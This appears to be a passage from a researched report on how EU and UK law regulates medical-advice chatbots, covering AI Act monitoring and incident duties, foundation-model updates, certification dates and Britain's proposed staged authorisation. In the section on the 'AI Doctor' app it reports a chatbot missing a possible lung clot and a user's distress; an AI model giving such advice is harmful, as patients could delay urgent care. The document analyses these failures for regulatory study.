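In May 2026 the European Commission adopted a regulation meant to make assessments more predictable. The industry association MedTech Europe welcomed it in *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026). The regulation's recertification rules will not apply to certificates that expire before 25 November 2027, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The firm adds that notified bodies doubt they have the staff to meet the new timelines.

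A larger revision, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would abolish fixed expiry dates and have notified bodies review products periodically according to risk. Losing the expiry date might matter little for a chatbot, because a developer could replace its foundation model many times in five years. Srivastava would let the riskiest authorisations run for 90 days. Frequent reviews would protect patients better than a distant expiry date, provided that a missed review had consequences. A maker loses its permission to sell a product when the certificate expires, whereas somebody would have to decide to act after a missed review.

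### What the AI Act adds

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. That assessment then also covers the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires makers to monitor their systems by "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Doctronic's contract with Utah requires less, because the company only has to report harm it becomes aware of.

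Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, but it does not specify how many conversations clinicians should read, or who should read them. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. Since the July 2026 amendments, it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Device makers may add the AI Act's elements to the plan they already have under the MDR if the protection is equivalent. For chatbots, a useful template would have the maker state how many failures the automated reviewer misses and what result would lead the maker to restrict the service.

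Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives makers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 after a death. For medical devices, however, the European Commission's draft guidance, *Article 73*, limits this duty to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Makers report harm to health to the authorities under device law, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks avoids duplicate reports. For example, if a chatbot missed a patient's blood clot, its maker would report that under the MDR, but might also have to report discrimination under the AI Act if the chatbot gave Turkish speakers consistently worse advice. Hospitals must tell the maker about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance.

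A maker also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", under the European Commission's *Article 43*. Examples in the Commission's *Recital 128* include a new operating system, a new software architecture and a change of purpose.

Lawmakers have moved the starting dates. Device makers originally had until August 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, gives them another year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now these:

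| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which AI Act duties device law already covers, and for every member state to have an AI sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements begin for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies for devices to apply for designation under the AI Act |
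| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which formally began to apply in August 2026. But these articles cover only high-risk systems, and the legal test for whether a device is high-risk does not apply until 2028. Device makers therefore probably have until then to comply with both articles.

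The dates and duties could change again. According to MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law during the negotiations so that makers would have a single set of rules, but the member states' governments insisted on keeping both sets. The association now hopes the revision of the MDR will make this change. Under the Commission's proposal for that revision, device rules would become the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). An expert quoted by Medical Device Network supported such a move but expected a "disorderly transition" first.

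### A certified chatbot gets a new model

Suppose a company sells the invented hip-replacement chatbot to hospitals in Germany and Spain. The company states that the chatbot explains wound care and tells patients which symptoms need urgent attention. The second function makes it a medical device. A literal reading of Rule 11 would put it in Class III, because a missed blood clot can kill. Under official guidance, the class also depends on how much the software's information drives the decision, so suppose the notified body accepts Class IIb and issues a certificate in March 2027, valid until March 2032.

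For the first 17 months, the company's duties as a device maker come from the MDR alone. It writes its yearly safety report and follows its surveillance plan. When a nurse in Seville finds that the chatbot told a patient with a blood clot to rest, the hospital alerts the company, which must report the incident even though the patient recovered.

The AI Act's requirements for devices begin on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, so this chatbot is exempt at first. The exemption could last indefinitely if the company never made such a change and the chatbot was not intended for public authorities.

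In January 2029 the foundation model's developer announces that it will retire the version the chatbot uses. The evidence that the chatbot refers urgent cases came from that version, so the company tests the successor and, as the MDR requires, tells its notified body about the planned change. The new model could affect every answer, so it would probably count as a significant design change, although the AI Act doesn't mention foundation models in this context. The exemption would then end, and the company would need an assessment against the AI Act's requirements before releasing the new version. If the developer retired the old model before the notified body had finished, the company would have to suspend the chatbot.

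Under the exemption, a company that switches models in July 2028 can put off the AI Act's requirements until its next significant change, while one that switches in September must meet them immediately. After the cutoff, companies therefore have a financial incentive to keep an old model, even if a newer one would be safer for patients.

Once the AI Act applies to the chatbot, the company has to decide at each update whether the change is substantial. Switching to a new foundation model probably is, but a patch to the existing one is harder to classify. Neither Article 43 nor the recital deals with a long series of small patches that together change the chatbot a great deal, and Srivastava's framework has the same gap.

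Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if its maker planned and documented them at the first assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, and it is of equally little help with a licensed foundation model. It also applies to systems that adapt themselves, and replacing one model with another is a different kind of change.

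The company may not know about an update. In the invented hospital, the developer replaced the model without telling anyone, and in Europe that could leave patients using a version that no notified body had considered. Article 25 of the AI Act offers some protection by requiring makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The duty covers suppliers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking it.

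Article 25 does not expressly require notice of updates or continued access to old versions. The company could reasonably argue that it can't comply without them, but a large developer might prefer to turn down medical customers. The duty also does not apply to devices until August 2028, so a company that launches earlier has to negotiate these terms itself.

Hospitals can run their own checks. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises organisations to validate new model versions on a fixed set of test data, update that set when necessary and compare the system's predictions with what happened to patients. A fixed set makes two versions easy to compare, but testers also need the new questions that King and colleagues recommend.

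The yearly report might also hide a bad model. If the company used three models in a year and one missed twice as many clots as the others, an average over the whole year would make the difference harder to see. The company should report results for each model separately, and its notified body could ask for this when it approves the surveillance plan.

### Chatbots that only offer information

The company could have avoided all these duties by selling a chatbot that offered only general information. The external legal assessment of jAImes, the Parkinson's chatbot, concluded that neither the device rules nor the high-risk rules applied to it, because general information was all it offered. The foundation therefore needed no certificate and had no duty under those rules to look for errors, but the team still checked for them by having neurologists read a random sample of conversations. The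 maker of a certified chatbot could satisfy its notified body with a surveillance plan and never draw such a sample.

The assessment's conclusion is plausible, because European law judges a product's purpose by its label, instructions and advertising, and the foundation consistently excludes diagnosis, dosing and changes of treatment. But a patient who asks jAImes about a drug for tremor may act on the answer as if it had come from a certified device.

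The AI Act lists systems intended for emergency triage as high-risk, whether or not they are medical devices. This classification also depends on intended purpose, so a general assistant that happens to advise people with chest pain can fall outside it.

OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of its launch of ChatGPT Health, but people there could still ask the ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms. The 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office the main supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system, and it can inspect the company's premises and impose fines. No American authority described so far has comparable routine powers over ChatGPT.

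However, the AI Office can only enforce the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which might include a death linked to medical advice. It does not require them to show how well a general chatbot recognises an emergency, or to have clinicians read a sample of its health conversations.

### Whether these chatbots can be approved as devices

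In 2023 Stephen Gilbert, a specialist in medical device regulation at Dresden University of Technology, argued with several colleagues that language-model chatbots which give medical advice need approval as medical devices. They wanted each product to have a clear purpose and limits that keep its answers within that purpose. Developers would have to avoid models not intended for health care, which ruled out most of those available. They also called for specific benchmarks and possibly clinical trials, and wanted a health professional to make the final clinical decision.

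By late 2024, many developers had ignored the medical device rules. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) lists 16 health products built on language models that were on the market or close to it. None was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States, although some, such as a tool for writing clinical notes, may not have needed approval.

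One of them, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, had an estimated five million downloads and an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. It had ranked among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in Google's store in the five largest EU countries. Its "AI Doctor" used GPT-4 and offered a choice of specialist personas. Users spent credits to ask it questions.

Freyer and colleagues tested the AI Doctor with three invented cases, and two doctors judged the answers. When a user described chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the AI Doctor suggested making an appointment with a cardiologist, when it should have advised immediate medical attention. When another user reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, it suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise, without mentioning a possible clot in the lungs. The third user had inherited a gene linked to her sister's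 fatal cancer and wrote, "not sure I can take this anymore". The AI Doctor recommended genetic advice but missed the need for mental health support.

Three conversations are too few to establish a failure rate, but any one of them would justify an investigation. The app said it was no substitute for professional advice, but Freyer and colleagues still considered it a medical device because it claimed a medical purpose. The law already required approval, and neither the developer nor the app store had complied. Freyer and colleagues argue that app stores have a legal duty to stop unsafe medical apps from reaching the public. Removing an app from a store would be much faster than pursuing a developer in another country.

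Freyer and colleagues also propose a middle way between those who think device rules slow progress too much and those who see no role for language models in medical decisions. Their proposal keeps approval but tries to make it attainable, with benchmarks suited to each task, prospective blinded trials where necessary, references to clinical guidelines in the answers, and sandboxes for trying new products. They note that regulators could choose not to enforce the rules for some types of product, as the FDA does with low-risk ones.

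This is a sensible programme for software that advises doctors. It suits patients who use a chatbot alone less well, because the earlier principle that a health professional should make the final decision would exclude much of what they use it for. An approved chatbot could still collect a patient's symptoms and pass them to a clinic, but if it told the patient to stay at home, no health professional would check that decision before the patient acted on it.

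A different objection concerns intended purpose. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that the MDR's approach to risk suits language models badly, even those specialised for medicine. A maker normally starts by defining what a device is for, then estimates the risks of that use, reduces them and monitors what remains.

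Their example is a tool that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergencies. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks about cancer. Another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers, so it is now assessing a disease that its maker never analysed. If the maker finds that the model invents symptoms and retrains it to stop, the retraining could introduce faults that the original risk analysis did not cover.

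Onitiu and colleagues leave open whether such models can fit under the MDR. They want makers to examine who will use the system, what those users will ask and what new hazards its training creates, and then use this to decide which uses they can defend.

Their argument is persuasive as advice on how to find risks, and the Oxford trial also showed how much a chatbot's results depend on what its users type. The argument is weaker as a case against holding a maker to a stated purpose. In law, the maker sets the intended purpose, and a doctor who asks about an abscess is using the tool outside it. The maker must consider such misuse where it is reasonably foreseeable. The maker could block the question, or test the tool on abscesses and apply to add them to the intended purpose. UpDoc's makers dealt with unplanned symptoms by locking the app.

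A chatbot that answers any health question cannot be limited so easily. Working backwards, its maker would find thousands of uses and could never produce good evidence for all of them. The maker might get approval for a few, such as advice on asthma, and have the chatbot refuse or redirect other questions. Or it could keep calling the product general information, and European law gives makers a strong reason to do so.

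### Britain's proposed L-plates

Britain left the EU before the MDR took full effect and still classifies devices under older rules, which put much software in Class I. Since June 2025, makers selling devices in Great Britain have had to follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), by deadlines close to the EU's.

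The MHRA opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. Companies in its pilot worked with the regulator on detecting invented statements in a language model's output, explaining AI predictions to clinicians and monitoring products in use. Their products included FAMOS, the monitoring service for hospital AI, and a Philips system that drafts part of a radiology report. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale, so the Airlock is closer to a joint research project than to Utah's sandbox, where patients get prescriptions while rules are suspended.

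In September 2025 the agency set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of the respondents, 73% did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more surveillance after release. People chose whether to respond, so these figures do not represent the public or the health service as a whole.

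The commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its main proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first go into use under close supervision and tight limits. It would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective with real patients, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life, a public way to look up safety problems with individual products, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

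HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the first stage could take place with healthcare providers that have shown they are ready to use AI. Makers would be able to get planned changes authorised in advance, and would have a process for reporting declining performance and new risks. Those that broke the law could face fines. The commission found that many makers declare their own AI products Class I, so the regulator knows little about the products' risks. The commission thinks some of these products may need outside scrutiny before anyone uses them.

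These proposals would bring Britain closer to staged certification than EU law does. A European certificate sets conditions and an expiry date, but the MDR has no general system for releasing a chatbot in stages, such as to 200 patients and then to 2,000. To make L-plates work, the MHRA would have to set pass marks for each stage. Doctronic's pilot in Utah began without any, and the MHRA could avoid that mistake by publishing its pass marks before the first patient uses a model.

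The public register would be more useful if it included how often people use each product, since a count of incidents alone does not give a failure rate. European makers already have to estimate use in their safety reports, so the MHRA could ask for a similar figure and publish it.

In a hospital, clinicians could supervise a new chatbot as an experienced driver supervises a learner, reading its conversations and taking over when it made a mistake. The commission wants contracts to divide responsibility between makers and healthcare providers, so that frontline staff don't carry all of it. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

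People who use a chatbot at home may have no supervisor. The commission recommends updating the definition of a medical device to clarify which software the MHRA regulates. If the new definition still depended mainly on what a maker claims, a general assistant could advise people about chest pain without ever having to go through a supervised stage. The recommendations are not binding, and when the commission reported, the government promised to respond formally later.
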